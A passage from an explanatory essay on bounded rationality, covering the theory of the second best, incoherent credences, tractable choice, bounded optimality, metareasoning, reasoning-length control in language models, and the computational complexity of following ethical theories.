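The best output is 5 tons. Free pollution causes overproduction, but the monopolist more than offsets this by making less to keep the price high, so output is only one ton too low. Removing both flaws makes matters better, but removing just one makes them worse.

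An agent's flaws can offset each other too. A planner that underestimates every journey by twenty minutes still arrives on time if its clock is twenty minutes fast. If an engineer corrects only the clock, the planner arrives late. The theorem implies that a change can bring an agent closer to the ideal without being an improvement, but not that such changes usually make things worse.

### Becoming less incoherent

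Staffel argues that rationality comes in degrees and that limited thinkers should try to approximate the ideal. Her answer to the problem of the second best, as Konek summarises it in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, is that for any incoherent set of credences (degrees of belief), some nudge towards coherence is guaranteed to make them more accurate and to reduce the loss from Dutch books.

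Suppose an agent gives rain a credence of 0.5 and no rain a credence of 0.6. It will pay \$1.10 for two tickets that together pay exactly \$1, so it is certain to lose 10 cents. We can measure its error by adding the squared distances of the two credences from the truth (1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't).

| Rain / no rain | Certain loss | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
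| 0.50 / 0.60 | 10 cents | 0.610 | 0.410 |
| 0.45 / 0.55 | none | 0.605 | 0.405 |
| 0.40 / 0.60 | none | 0.720 | 0.320 |

Lowering both credences by 0.05 reduces the error whether or not it rains. Lowering only the credence in rain also makes the agent coherent, but increases the error if it rains.

The meaning of "less incoherent" also depends on how we measure incoherence. One measure divides the certain loss by the total stakes and takes the worst case. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in a statement and 0.5 in its negation, which gives a rate of 0.05. The agent also has a credence of only 0.9 in a tautology, which gives a rate of 0.1. The measure counts only the larger rate, so correcting the first mistake doesn't change the score.

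Babic points out that even a sensible change, such as updating on evidence in the standard Bayesian way, can make an incoherent agent more incoherent. For example, a doctor gives a positive test a probability of 20 percent, but gives "positive and ill" and "positive and healthy" 12 percent each. These two should add up to 20 percent but add up to 24, so a bookmaker can win 4 cents from the doctor per dollar staked. If the test is positive, the doctor divides each figure by 0.2, ends up with 60 percent for "ill" and 60 percent for "healthy", and can now lose 20 cents per dollar. If the test is negative and the doctor's figures for that result add up, the incoherence disappears. How coherent the doctor ends up is therefore partly luck, which Babic sees as a difficulty for comparing how rational incoherent agents are.

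The halting bet shows a more serious limit. An agent that gives "this program halts" a credence of 0.4 would become more accurate by moving towards the truth, which is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it runs forever. But it doesn't know which value is correct, so it doesn't know which way to move. In the rain example, the agent could see the mistake in its own numbers, but when sentences are complicated, even finding a mistake can be intractable. A credence of one half in "some setting of these switches meets all these conditions" is never coherent by the ordinary axioms, and finding out whether to raise or lower it means solving SAT. Logical induction is a computable standard for such cases, though it guarantees good credences only in the long run.

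Konek thinks Staffel's strategy needs a small change, because safety from Dutch books isn't the main thing that makes credences good guides to action. An agent that is certain of one arbitrary setting of the switches is perfectly safe from Dutch books but may still choose terribly.

### Deciding in brackets

Camara (2021) proves in *Computationally Tractable Choice* that a limited agent may have to make choices that violate the axioms to do well. The agent makes many decisions at once, each from its own short menu of gambles. Camara calls its choices *rational* if they maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function, however strange, and asks which rational choices are also tractable. Fifty decisions with two options each take only 100 entries to describe but allow $2^{50}$ combinations. In a later note, Camara calls it almost tautological that real choices must be tractable.

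Suppose you can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. You can order an apple and a pear, and for each you choose whether it is delivered if a coin lands heads or if the same coin lands tails. The best plan is to order one fruit for heads and the other for tails, so that you always get one. If you consider each fruit separately, heads and tails look equally good, and you may order both for heads and go hungry half the time.

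Suppose there are many fruits, and your order for each one sets a switch to on or off. Chance then picks one of many conditions, each involving only two switches, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off". A fruit arrives if the setting of its switch meets that condition, and you get to eat if at least one arrives. The best plan is therefore the one that meets the most conditions, and finding it is NP-hard.

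Camara found a reduction of this kind for every utility function that treats all the decisions alike, unless the function is a simple sum:

$$u(x) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \dots + u_n(x_n).$$

When utility is a sum with one term per decision, the agent can make each decision without considering the others, which economists call *narrow choice bracketing*. So if P differs from NP, an agent whose choices are tractable, obey the expected-utility axioms and treat all decisions alike must behave as if it made each decision separately. For an investor who cares only about total income, this means being indifferent to risk, so a risk-averse investor can't maximise expected utility quickly on all such menus.

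If the decisions differ in kind, the brackets can be a little wider. For each place they might live, someone could choose sunscreen and a winter coat separately, and then choose where to live with both in mind. Camara shows, assuming a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, that tractable choices that obey the axioms always have this form, with each decision depending on only a few of those still to be made.

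Bracketing can greatly reduce expected value. Suppose an investor values total income at its square root and has 98 decisions to make, and exactly one of 100 equally likely events will occur. For each decision, a *common* option pays \$1 if event 99 or event 100 occurs, while a *private* option pays \$1 in one event that belongs to that decision alone. Considered separately, the common option is always better, because it has a 2 percent chance of paying instead of 1 percent. An investor who brackets therefore picks it all 98 times, which gives a 2 percent chance of \$98 and otherwise nothing. The expected value is $0.02 \times \sqrt{98}$, or about 0.20.

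A *greedy* investor makes the decisions in order, taking into account what they have already chosen but not what is still to come. They pick the common option first because it adds 0.02, while a private one adds 0.01. A second common option would add only about 0.008, since it pays in the same events as the first, so they pick private options after that. Their expected value is 0.99, the best possible. With 9,998 decisions and 10,000 events, the greedy investor gets almost 1, compared with about 0.02 for the investor who brackets.

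Camara proves that, for a large class of goals including this one, no tractable method that obeys the axioms can guarantee any fixed share of the best result as the number of decisions grows. The proof assumes something slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The greedy method guarantees at least half of the best result, but it violates the continuity axiom because it gives a tiny gain on an early decision priority over any gain on later ones.

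An agent can also take any quick method that obeys the axioms, work out both that method's choice and the greedy choice, and use whichever has the higher expected value. On these menus, the agent then never does worse than the original method and is still guaranteed at least half of the best result. But its choices no longer fit any single utility function, so someone who judged the agent only by how consistent its choices are would call it irrational.

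The result concerns methods that have to work on every menu of this kind. As Camara notes, an agent can memorise the best choices for any finite set of menus, so a designer who knows that the agent will face only a few can have both consistency and good results. The proof also doesn't show that inconsistency is better in general, since an agent that chooses at random may get almost nothing. Defenders of the axioms could reply that a trader can sometimes exploit inconsistent choices through a series of offers that each look attractive on their own. Camara's agent faces one set of menus and no such trader, so his proof doesn't show how much of the greedy investor's advantage would remain if there were one.

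## Choosing the best program for a limited machine

Camara's greedy investor does well with choices that violate the axioms, so the designer of a limited agent needs some standard other than consistency. One option is to take the agent's machine as given and look for the program that gets the best results on it, which computer scientists call *bounded optimal*. Several older standards for limited agents sound similar but are used to judge different things.

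### What each standard judges

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953) proposed a model of choice for organisms with limited computational ability, to replace the "economic man" who can always calculate the best action. Simon later used the word *satisficing* for setting an aspiration level and taking the first option that reaches it. Suppose offers for a used bicycle are equally likely to be anything from \$0 to \$100, and waiting for each one costs \$2. A seller who holds out for \$80 waits for five offers on average and sells for \$90 on average, which leaves \$80 after waiting costs. Holding out for \$95 leaves only \$57.50 on average, and accepting anything from \$50 up leaves \$71. The best level is \$80, but a seller who always holds out for \$95 is still satisficing.

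A *calculatively rational* program eventually outputs the action that would have been best when it started. A chess program can meet this standard by searching every line of play to the end, although this might take $10^{50}$ times as long as the rules allow.

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed *type II rationality*, which means maximising expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by spending time on deliberation. By this standard, a chess player should stop thinking when further thought would improve the move by less than the time is worth.

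| Standard | A chess program meets it if |
|---|---|
| Satisficing | it plays the first move that it rates as good enough |
| Calculative rationality | it finds the best move, however late |
| Type II rationality | before each move, it carries out exactly those calculations that are worth their time |
| Bounded optimality | no other program for the same computer would win more points |

### Why the choice is between programs

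In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argue that artificial intelligence should aim for bounded optimality, which means finding the best program for a limited machine. Type II rationality comes close, but it applies to one decision at a time. Before each move in a game, the program would have to work out which positions are worth examining, and this often takes more computation than the search it is supposed to shorten. A program includes every step the machine takes, even those that decide what to compute, and it is what a designer controls.

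Their definition is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_{E} p(E)\,V(l, M, E),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, $p(E)$ is the probability that the agent faces environment $E$, and $V(l, M, E)$ is the utility of what happens there when $M$ runs program $l$. Slow thinking lowers $V$ automatically. A chess program that is still searching when its clock runs out loses the game, however good the move it would have found.

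A perfectly rational agent maximises over all functions from observations to actions, including those that no program on $M$ can carry out in time. Bounded optimality excludes those functions. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because this number is finite, at least one program does as well as any other, so a bounded optimal program always exists.

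### Sorting mail against the clock

Russell and Subramanian study a very simple kind of agent so that they can find a bounded-optimal program and prove that it is bounded-optimal. The agent has a few decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality, which is the average value of the action the procedure recommends. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When the deadline arrives, the agent takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

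Suppose procedure A takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, B takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds.

| Program | Procedures finish after | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 s | 0.16 |
| C | 7 s | 0.21 |
| A, then C | 2 s and 9 s | 0.21 |
| B | 5 s | 0.25 |
| A, then B | 2 s and 7 s | 0.25 |

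If the agent runs A and then B, it has only A's answer when the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, which happens half the time. It has B's answer when the deadline falls after 7 seconds, which happens three times in ten. The expected value is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and no list does better. Although C is the best procedure, it adds nothing to the best programs because it usually finishes too late. If the agent knew that it had 8 seconds, it should run C alone, because lists can help only when the deadline is uncertain.

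Russell and Subramanian then simulate a machine that reads the zip code on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The letters come at irregular intervals. The machine can choose from 40 neural networks with running times of 1 to 40 seconds, and a network that runs for $t$ seconds reads a code correctly with probability $1 - e^{-0.9t}$. This probability is 59 percent for a one-second network and 93 percent for a three-second one. If no network finishes in time, the letter goes to a reject bin.

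A real sorting machine of the time used a single network. In the simulation, the best list and the best single network both worked best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the list gained about 7 percent more utility on the same hardware. Starting the list with a quick network sends fewer letters to the reject bin. The list's advantage grew as arrival times became more irregular. The plausible rule of using the network that finishes in time for half of the letters did far worse than the best single network when letters came more than five seconds apart.

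The best list for this agent is easy to find. Its procedures can always run in order of increasing quality, which leaves $2^{40}$ possible lists, about a trillion. Filling in a table of partial lists finds the best one in only about a million steps. This works because the procedures are fixed and their running times and qualities are known. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when designers can choose from a wider range of programs.

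### When the deadline is unknown

A strictly optimal program may lose its title as soon as someone adds a little memory to the machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Let $V^*(l, M, n)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ achieves in any environment of complexity $n$. The program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

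$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n),$$

where $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster. The same $k$ has to work against every rival, at every level of complexity above $n_0$.

Suppose one program solves a task in $2^n$ steps and another does it in $n^2$. To keep up, the slower program needs a machine about 2,600 times faster when $n$ is 20, and about 700 million times faster when $n$ is 40. No constant speedup is enough for all $n$, so the slower program isn't asymptotically bounded optimal. A program that always takes three times as long as the best one qualifies. The standard is lenient because the speedup $k$ may be any constant. A program that needs a machine a million times faster can still qualify, though a designer would hardly call it good.

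With this standard, Russell and Subramanian show how to handle an unknown deadline if one can write a good program for each known deadline. The agent runs the program for a 1-second deadline, then the ones for 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. When the real deadline arrives, it uses the best answer so far.

A machine four times as fast makes up for the wasted work. Suppose a rival program has an answer after $t$ seconds. The first deadline in the series that is at least $t$ is less than $2t$, and all the programs up to and including that deadline take less than $4t$ seconds in total. The faster machine therefore has an answer at least as good within $t$ seconds.

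In the example with procedures A, B and C, the agent runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, A for the next two deadlines, and C for the 8-second one. On the faster machine, A finishes after half a second and C after 2.75 seconds. The expected quality is about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best list on the original machine. The best list would reach about 0.58 on the faster machine, so most of this gain comes from the hardware, and not knowing the deadline lowers the expected quality only slightly.

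The agent still needs to know when to stop. It can receive a signal at the deadline, or, if each second of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the designer can set an aspiration level, and the agent can stop once it finds a result that good. Satisficing is then part of a program that is provably close to the best.

### Thinking about how much to think

An agent that decides how much to think must also think about that decision. A driver could spend one minute estimating whether studying the map for ten minutes would save enough time to be worthwhile, but could also ask whether that minute is worthwhile, and so on without end. This regress seems to make it inconsistent to describe limited agents as choosing the best way to decide, because an agent that can't find the best action can hardly be expected to find the best procedure for finding it.

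Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, answers this objection by following the regress to its end. The driver's options include the routes, the ways of choosing a route, the ways of choosing among those ways, and so on. Lipman continues this sequence *transfinitely*, meaning past every finite level. The resulting model includes everything the driver perceives as an option, including every way of getting a clearer view of the options. No further level remains from which to question the choice, so the driver must take whichever option looks best.

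A model in which a limited agent takes the best option it perceives is therefore consistent. But the agent may perceive its options poorly, and no machine can work through infinitely many levels before it acts. The result helps economists describe limited agents more than it helps engineers build them.

Even one level of *metareasoning*, deciding which computations to carry out before acting, can be too much for the engineer. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, give the example of a newspaper company that has a few hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities and knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, for a saving of 2.5. With a sixth hour, it should abandon that plan and spend all six on the third city, for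 a saving of 4.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing the time is NP-complete, by a reduction from the problem of packing a bag of limited capacity. Three cities and six hours are still easy to handle, and the proof doesn't rule out a fast method when the numbers are small. The problem is also easy if each extra hour saves less than the one before, because the company can always spend the next hour where it saves most. Many programs don't meet this condition, because they need a set-up phase during which nothing improves.

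Metareasoning is harder when the results of thinking are uncertain. Suppose a robot at the edge of a gap doesn't know whether it has reached a staircase, a hole it could jump over, or a canyon. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, but if it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen for it to land. The best first test depends on which tests can follow it, and Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing tests is PSPACE-hard in general.

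They add that these results aren't meant as an argument against metareasoning. Some versions of the metareasoning problem are much easier. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) considers an agent that sees the full state of its world and uses a fixed, polynomial-time planner. Deciding when this agent should keep planning and when it should act is P-complete, so it can be done in polynomial time.

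### Who pays for the search

Defenders of bounded optimality can reply that the agent doesn't have to find its own best program. A designer, evolution or training finds it once, and the agent benefits for the rest of its life. The time saved can far exceed the time spent searching. Suppose it takes a year of computing to find a better sorting program, and the program saves a hundredth of a second per letter. If the machines sort ten billion letters a year, they save over three years of running time annually, so they recover the year spent searching in about four months.

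This assumes that the search succeeds, but the designer's problem can be as hard as the agent's. For a small machine in a world with hidden states, finding the bounded-optimal program in effect means finding the best policy with a short description, which is intractable. For some planning problems, even getting within a constant factor of the best policy is intractable. Evolution and training can't avoid this, since a computer could simulate either one. They also tend to improve a program bit by bit, and by the theorem of the second best, improving one part doesn't always improve the whole.

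Russell and Subramanian give a guarantee for their simple agents. If every learned procedure is within 0.03 of the best of its size, every estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the truth, and the environment doesn't change in the meantime, then the finished program is within 0.05 of the optimum. They also point out that a small program that keeps learning may have no stable best form and may have to rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete. The agent would then have to spend computation on the search repeatedly.

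So the reply moves the regress without ending it. At some point, someone uses a search method that nobody has shown to be the best. This doesn't undermine bounded optimality, which depends on a program's results and not on how the program was found. A designer can also use the standard without knowing the optimum. For example, anyone could find that Russell and Subramanian's rule of thumb for choosing a network is worse than the best list by running both on the same letters. Such a comparison can't show how much better a third program would be, and it is only reliable to the extent that the test letters resemble the real ones.

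### "It was the best this machine could do"

If the standard for an agent depends on its machine, designers can use the machine to excuse poor performance. Someone who wires a calculator so that it can only display 7 can truthfully claim that the calculator runs the best program available to it. If we count every feature of an agent as part of its machine, only one program is available, and whatever the agent does is optimal.

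To block this, we have to define the machine before looking at its behaviour, and include only what the designer couldn't change. For a sorting machine, that includes the chip's speed but not the choice of network, so a designer who chose a bad network can't claim that the machine did the best it could. The designer is also responsible for the hardware. If a company equips a car with a computer too slow to recognise pedestrians, the company may be negligent even if the software is bounded optimal.

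Bounded optimality also excuses a program's mistakes only relative to the chosen utility function and the expected mix of environments. If the goal is bad, a bounded-optimal program pursues it as well as the machine allows. And since the standard averages over environments, the best program may make terrible mistakes in rare ones. To rule out such mistakes, a designer has to penalize them heavily enough in the utility function or require a good result in the worst case.

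### People as limited machines

In 2020 the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out *resource-rational analysis*, which explains human thinking as a good use of limited mental resources. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes how a researcher adds a penalty for thinking to the agent's utility function and works out which way of deciding is best overall. An apparent mistake may then turn out to be a sensible way to save mental effort. Others have extended the approach to morality under the name resource-rational contractualism.

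Nobody can directly see which possibilities a person considers while planning, so Frederick Callaway and colleagues (2022) designed a task that recorded them as clicks. Participants chose routes on a screen where each place hid a gain or a loss. They could click on a place to reveal it, but every click cost something. The researchers could then compare the clicks with those of an optimal planner.

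In a simplified version, the player must take one of three routes, each equally likely to gain or lose 10 points. Clicking on a route reveals its value. A player who doesn't click scores 0 on average. If each click deducts 1 point, revealing all three routes brings an average score of 4.5. The best strategy is to click until a gain appears, but at most twice, because after two losses the player should take the third route whatever its value. This strategy scores 6 on average. If each click deducts more than 5 points, the player shouldn't click at all.

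Callaway and colleagues found that people adapted their planning to the task broadly as the optimal model predicts, and that the model described their planning better than any single rule of thumb. People also departed from the model in systematic ways, which might be due to mental limits that researchers haven't identified.

Critics distrust that last move, because a researcher who can add costs freely can make any behaviour look optimal. In the simplified game, a player who never clicks when a click costs 1 point would seem to be making a mistake. But if each click also takes mental effort worth 4.5 points, the total is 5.5, and not clicking is right. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes a similar habit among Bayesians, who hold that nobody should refuse free information and attribute apparent exceptions to a hidden cost.

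The charge is fair when a researcher fits the cost to the same behaviour it is supposed to explain. It is weaker if the researcher then uses the fitted cost to predict new behaviour. The player with an effort cost of 4.5 should start clicking if clicks become free, since the total cost is then below 5. No constant effort cost can explain a player who refuses to click at a price of 1 but clicks at a price of 2. An advantage of Callaway's design is that the experimenters set part of the cost themselves.

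### Games in which thinking costs something

Bounded optimality assumes that the environments and their probabilities are given. If other agents are choosing programs too, each agent's best program depends on what the others choose. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) model this as a game in which each player picks a program and loses utility for the computation its program uses.

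Such a game may have no Nash equilibrium, meaning no choice of programs in which each is a best response to the others. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), an earlier version of their work, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors with a penalty for choosing at random. In the ordinary game, both players choose at random in equilibrium. But whatever the opponent does, some fixed choice does at least as well on average as a random one, and it now also avoids the penalty, so neither player would choose at random. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium either, because a player who isn't winning could switch to the choice that beats the opponent's. According to *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014), an equilibrium is guaranteed if randomising carries no penalty and the relevant probabilities are computable.

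Cooperation can also become stable when players have to pay for computation. In a prisoner's dilemma with 100 rounds, suppose each player earns \$3 a round when both cooperate, and a player who defects alone earns \$5. If computation is free, players defect from the start, because defecting in the last round is always profitable, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. But to defect only in the last round, a player has to count the rounds. If the memory for counting costs more than the extra \$2, a player does better to start by cooperating and then copy the other player's previous move. Two players who do this cooperate throughout.

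### Language models that decide how long to reason

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Engineers measure its length in *tokens*, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Each token takes time and money to generate, so deciding how long to reason is a metareasoning problem, and training is a way to solve it in advance.

Models that always reason at length waste computation on easy questions, a problem that *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) calls overthinking. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two remedies from 2025. Engineers can cut the reasoning off or extend it to fit a budget, or stop it once the answer stops changing. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) let the user set an acceptable error rate. Their method stops the reasoning when the model is confident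 enough, and stops it early on problems the model seems unable to solve.

Other researchers train the model itself to decide how much to reason. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, Nicolò De Sabbata, Griffiths and colleagues reward reasoning that makes the right answer more probable and subtract a penalty for its length, much as Good proposed. Their models used 20 to 37 percent fewer tokens with about the same accuracy. *AdaptThink* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to skip the reasoning on easy mathematics problems. Its answers became 53 percent shorter on average, and its accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points.

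Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model of the same size to begin each answer by choosing between no reasoning, brief reasoning and long reasoning. It solved 78.2 percent of a standard mathematics test, close to its accuracy before training. It was right more often when it chose brief reasoning than when it chose long reasoning, which suggests that it had learned to recognise easy problems.

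These models decide about one question at a time. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams in which 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions shared one token budget, and each question was worth a stated number of points. This is Conitzer and Sandholm's problem of dividing time, except that the models must also estimate how long each question will take.

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and ignored how many points each was worth. On average, each model used about a third of its reasoning on questions it had failed even with a large budget for that question alone. On the 5-question exams, the models scored an average of 2.6 points higher than when each question had a separate, equal budget. On the 20-question exams, all seven models scored lower than with separate budgets, by an average of 5 points. The comparison isn't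 perfect, because a model that gets each question separately also can't be distracted by the others.

Fan and colleagues also made the hardest questions worth the least. The two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower when these questions came first than when the easy, valuable ones did. Telling the models to plan the budget led most of them to attempt more questions, but not to favour the valuable ones. The seven models tested don't include the strongest commercial ones, which may do better.

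This is probably because developers mostly train and test models on separate questions, where ignoring the rest of the exam does no harm. A program that is good in that environment can be bad in one where questions share a budget. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore train models to predict how much reasoning a question will need and to skip questions that aren't worth the effort.

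A separate component can also decide what an agent should work on next. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tests this with three leading models on four benchmarks. The component improved results in every comparison at the main budget settings, and the agent using it often kept improving at budgets where the ordinary agent had stopped, so the extra level of thinking was worth the computation it used in these tests.

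*Budget Internalization* (2026) describes a trade-off in training a model for a particular budget. The model becomes more accurate within that budget but benefits less from reasoning for longer. The best program for one machine may therefore not be the best for a faster one.

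## How hard ethical theories are to follow

Bounded optimality ranks programs by a utility function chosen in advance. For an agent that should act ethically, a moral theory has to supply the goal, and the main theories require the agent to work out different things. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available act has a better outcome. Deontologists hold that an act is right if it conforms to certain duties or rules. Virtue ethicists begin with character and consider what a courageous or fair person would do.

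Stenseke treats following each theory as a computational problem and leaves open how the agent solves it. A consequentialist agent receives a list of possible acts and must output the best one. An agent that follows duties receives facts and rules and must output an act that the rules allow. For virtue ethics, he focuses on the ability to learn, because nobody has described the rest of a good character in computational terms. The agent receives examples of virtuous conduct and must classify new cases correctly.

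### Finding the best outcome

An agent with access to an oracle that gives the moral value of any act's outcome could find the best of $n$ possible acts by asking $n$ questions. If outcomes have several kinds of value, such as pleasure and fairness, and these add up, the agent needs $n$ questions for each kind, which is still easy.

The difficulty begins when the agent can combine acts. Two drugs may each help a patient but kill the patient when taken together, so the agent has to evaluate the combination as well as each drug. Order can also matter. For example, warning a village before opening a floodgate is better than warning it afterwards.

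| Possible acts | Plans of one or two acts, order ignored | Plans of any length, order ignored | Plans of any length, order counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | about $6.6 \times 10^{18}$ |

The last entry would take about 200 years at a billion questions a second. This is the salad bar problem applied to acts whose combined values follow no pattern. But an agent whose acts mostly don't affect one another can consider them one at a time.

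Real agents must infer outcomes from evidence because they have no oracle. Stenseke describes a trolley accident using eight yes-or-no facts, including whether it is raining, whether the operators are stressed and whether someone has pulled the lever. The probability of each fact depends directly on only a few of the others. A computer can answer any question about these eight facts by going through all 256 combinations, but for large networks of this kind, even roughly estimating a probability is NP-hard.

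The amount of computation needed depends heavily on the shape of the network. If 100 facts form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, a program can work through them in a few hundred steps, even though there are $2^{100}$ possible combinations. But the causes of a real accident may not form a chain, and an agent that assumes they do may leave out an important link.

Stenseke also describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. While a babysitter watches one child, the others get up to new mischief. In 1994 Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that dividing attention optimally in problems of this kind is PSPACE-hard, even when nothing is random. Telling whether the best schedule achieves anything is just as hard. A fast method therefore can't guarantee even a hundredth of the best result, because running it would quickly answer that question.

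### Rules and other people

An agent can follow a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" with a single lookup, provided that it recognises X and somebody has established that Y is right. Meeting those two conditions takes most of the effort. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions, but a robot in a classroom could harm a child in too many ways to list. The robot could also obey the rule by doing nothing.

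The Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like them to treat you", gives a test for which acts are right. An agent with 20 possible acts and 50 preferences can check every act against every preference in 1,000 steps. But a judge who applied the rule this way could never send anyone to prison, because the judge wouldn't want to be imprisoned. A better version uses the preferences of everyone affected. For 1,000 people with 50 preferences each, checking the same 20 acts takes a million steps, which a computer can do almost instantly, but finding out what all those people prefer is harder.

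People also react to what the agent does and to what they expect it to do. Suppose an agent considers four possible models of another person, each of which contains four models of the agent, and so on for four levels. It then has to solve $4^4 = 256$ planning problems with hidden states, each of which may be intractable. In experiments that Stenseke cites, people reasoned to an average depth of about one and a half levels.

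A community might want rules that nobody gains by breaking and, among those, the ones that serve everyone best. This means finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, which is NP-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that even guaranteeing an equilibrium with a total payoff close to the highest is intractable. A designer can sometimes avoid the calculation by changing the game. If one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, each can guarantee themselves at least half by their own valuation without computing an equilibrium.

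Rules can also conflict with each other. Logicians study this with *deontic logic*, a formal language for obligations and permissions in which $OA$ means that $A$ is obligatory. In the standard version, $OA$ is true if $A$ holds in every world where all obligations are met. One of its axioms is

$$O(A \rightarrow B) \rightarrow (OA \rightarrow OB),$$

so if it ought to be the case that $A$ implies $B$, and $A$ is obligatory, then $B$ is obligatory too.

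Applying a rule book to one situation is much easier than showing that its rules never conflict. Suppose a hospital robot's rules depend on 30 yes-or-no facts. The robot can quickly check whether locking a door tonight would break a rule. To find out whether the rules could ever require the same door to be both locked and open, it may have to search about a billion situations. In common deontic logics, which formalize obligation and permission, the general version of the second task is PSPACE-complete. Some richer logics, which also describe which agent brings about what, are undecidable. In 2013, Guido Governatori and colleagues built a deontic logic with fast reasoning methods, but only simple statements and their negations can be obligatory or permitted in it.

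### Learning from good examples

Suppose an agent has to learn which acts are courageous from examples that a wise person has labelled. It chooses from a set of $H$ possible rules, one of which is right. To find a rule that is wrong in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new cases, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{H}{\delta}$$

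examples and pick any rule that fits them all. This assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the examples.

If the agent considers a million rules and accepts a 5 percent error rate and a 1 percent risk of failure, about 370 examples are enough. Now suppose that each act has 20 yes-or-no features and the agent considers every possible way of sorting acts by those features. The formula then gives about 14.5 million examples, although there are only about a million different acts, so the agent could simply memorise the right answer for each one. To learn from fewer examples, it must rule out most definitions of courage before it starts, so its designer has to decide which ones to keep.

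Even with enough examples, finding a rule that fits them may be hard. A rule might say that an act is courageous if it is dangerous and useful, or if it is honest and unpopular. In 1988 Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved that learning such two-part rules is intractable if the agent has to state its answer in that form. But the rule can also be written as four conditions that must all hold, including "dangerous or honest" and "useful or unpopular". An agent that may answer in this second form can learn the rule quickly.

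### What a perfect machine would have to do

Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible rests on these results, each of which depends on a particular demand.

| Source of difficulty | The hard task | A similar task that is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of acts | find the best plan when the values follow no pattern | find the best plan when the values add up |
| Causal inference | handle every network of causes | handle chains and similar networks |
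| Strategic interaction | find the best equilibrium | find some correlated equilibrium, in many kinds of game |
| Deontic logic | find out whether the rules can ever conflict | check the rules in one situation |
| Learning | state the rule in a prescribed form | use any form that predicts well |

If a theory requires even one of the hard tasks, nobody can build a machine that follows it perfectly and quickly in every case, given assumptions such as P ≠ NP. The strictest form of consequentialism requires several. But a machine could perfectly follow a theory that consisted of 20 clear prohibitions, because it could always comply by doing nothing. Few deontologists would accept such a theory, because most also recognise a duty to help others. An agent that has to help as effectively as possible faces the hard tasks again.

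Stenseke mostly considers exact solutions, partly because anyone who accepts an approximation has to decide how close is close enough. That decision matters more in ethics than in planning delivery routes. If the best rescue plan saves 1,000 people, a plan within 1 percent of it may leave ten of them to die. Morally perfect people are impossible for the same reasons as morally perfect machines, unless people can do something that no computer can.

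### Comparing the theories

Researchers disagree about whether deontology, or duty-based ethics, is easier to compute than consequentialism, as its reputation suggests. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defined a condition that an act must satisfy under each theory and analysed how long it takes to check. He found that consequentialism and deontology belong to equivalent complexity classes and that hedonism is less complex.

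Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) extended ethical principles from single acts to whole plans. In a 2020 paper, they found that a program can check a plan against a duty-based principle in time proportional to the plan's length, whereas judging it by utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete. The duty-based check is quick if the program already has a list of acts that are wrong in themselves and only has to look for them in the plan. But to find out whether a plan has the best outcome, the program has to compare it with every alternative, which is itself a planning problem.

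Principles of avoiding harm fall in between. Lindner and colleagues found them co-NP-complete, which means that confirming that a plan complies is as hard as showing that a SAT problem has no solution. One natural way to test whether a plan caused some harm is to check whether leaving out some of its steps would have prevented the harm, but a plan with 40 steps has about a trillion combinations of steps to leave out.

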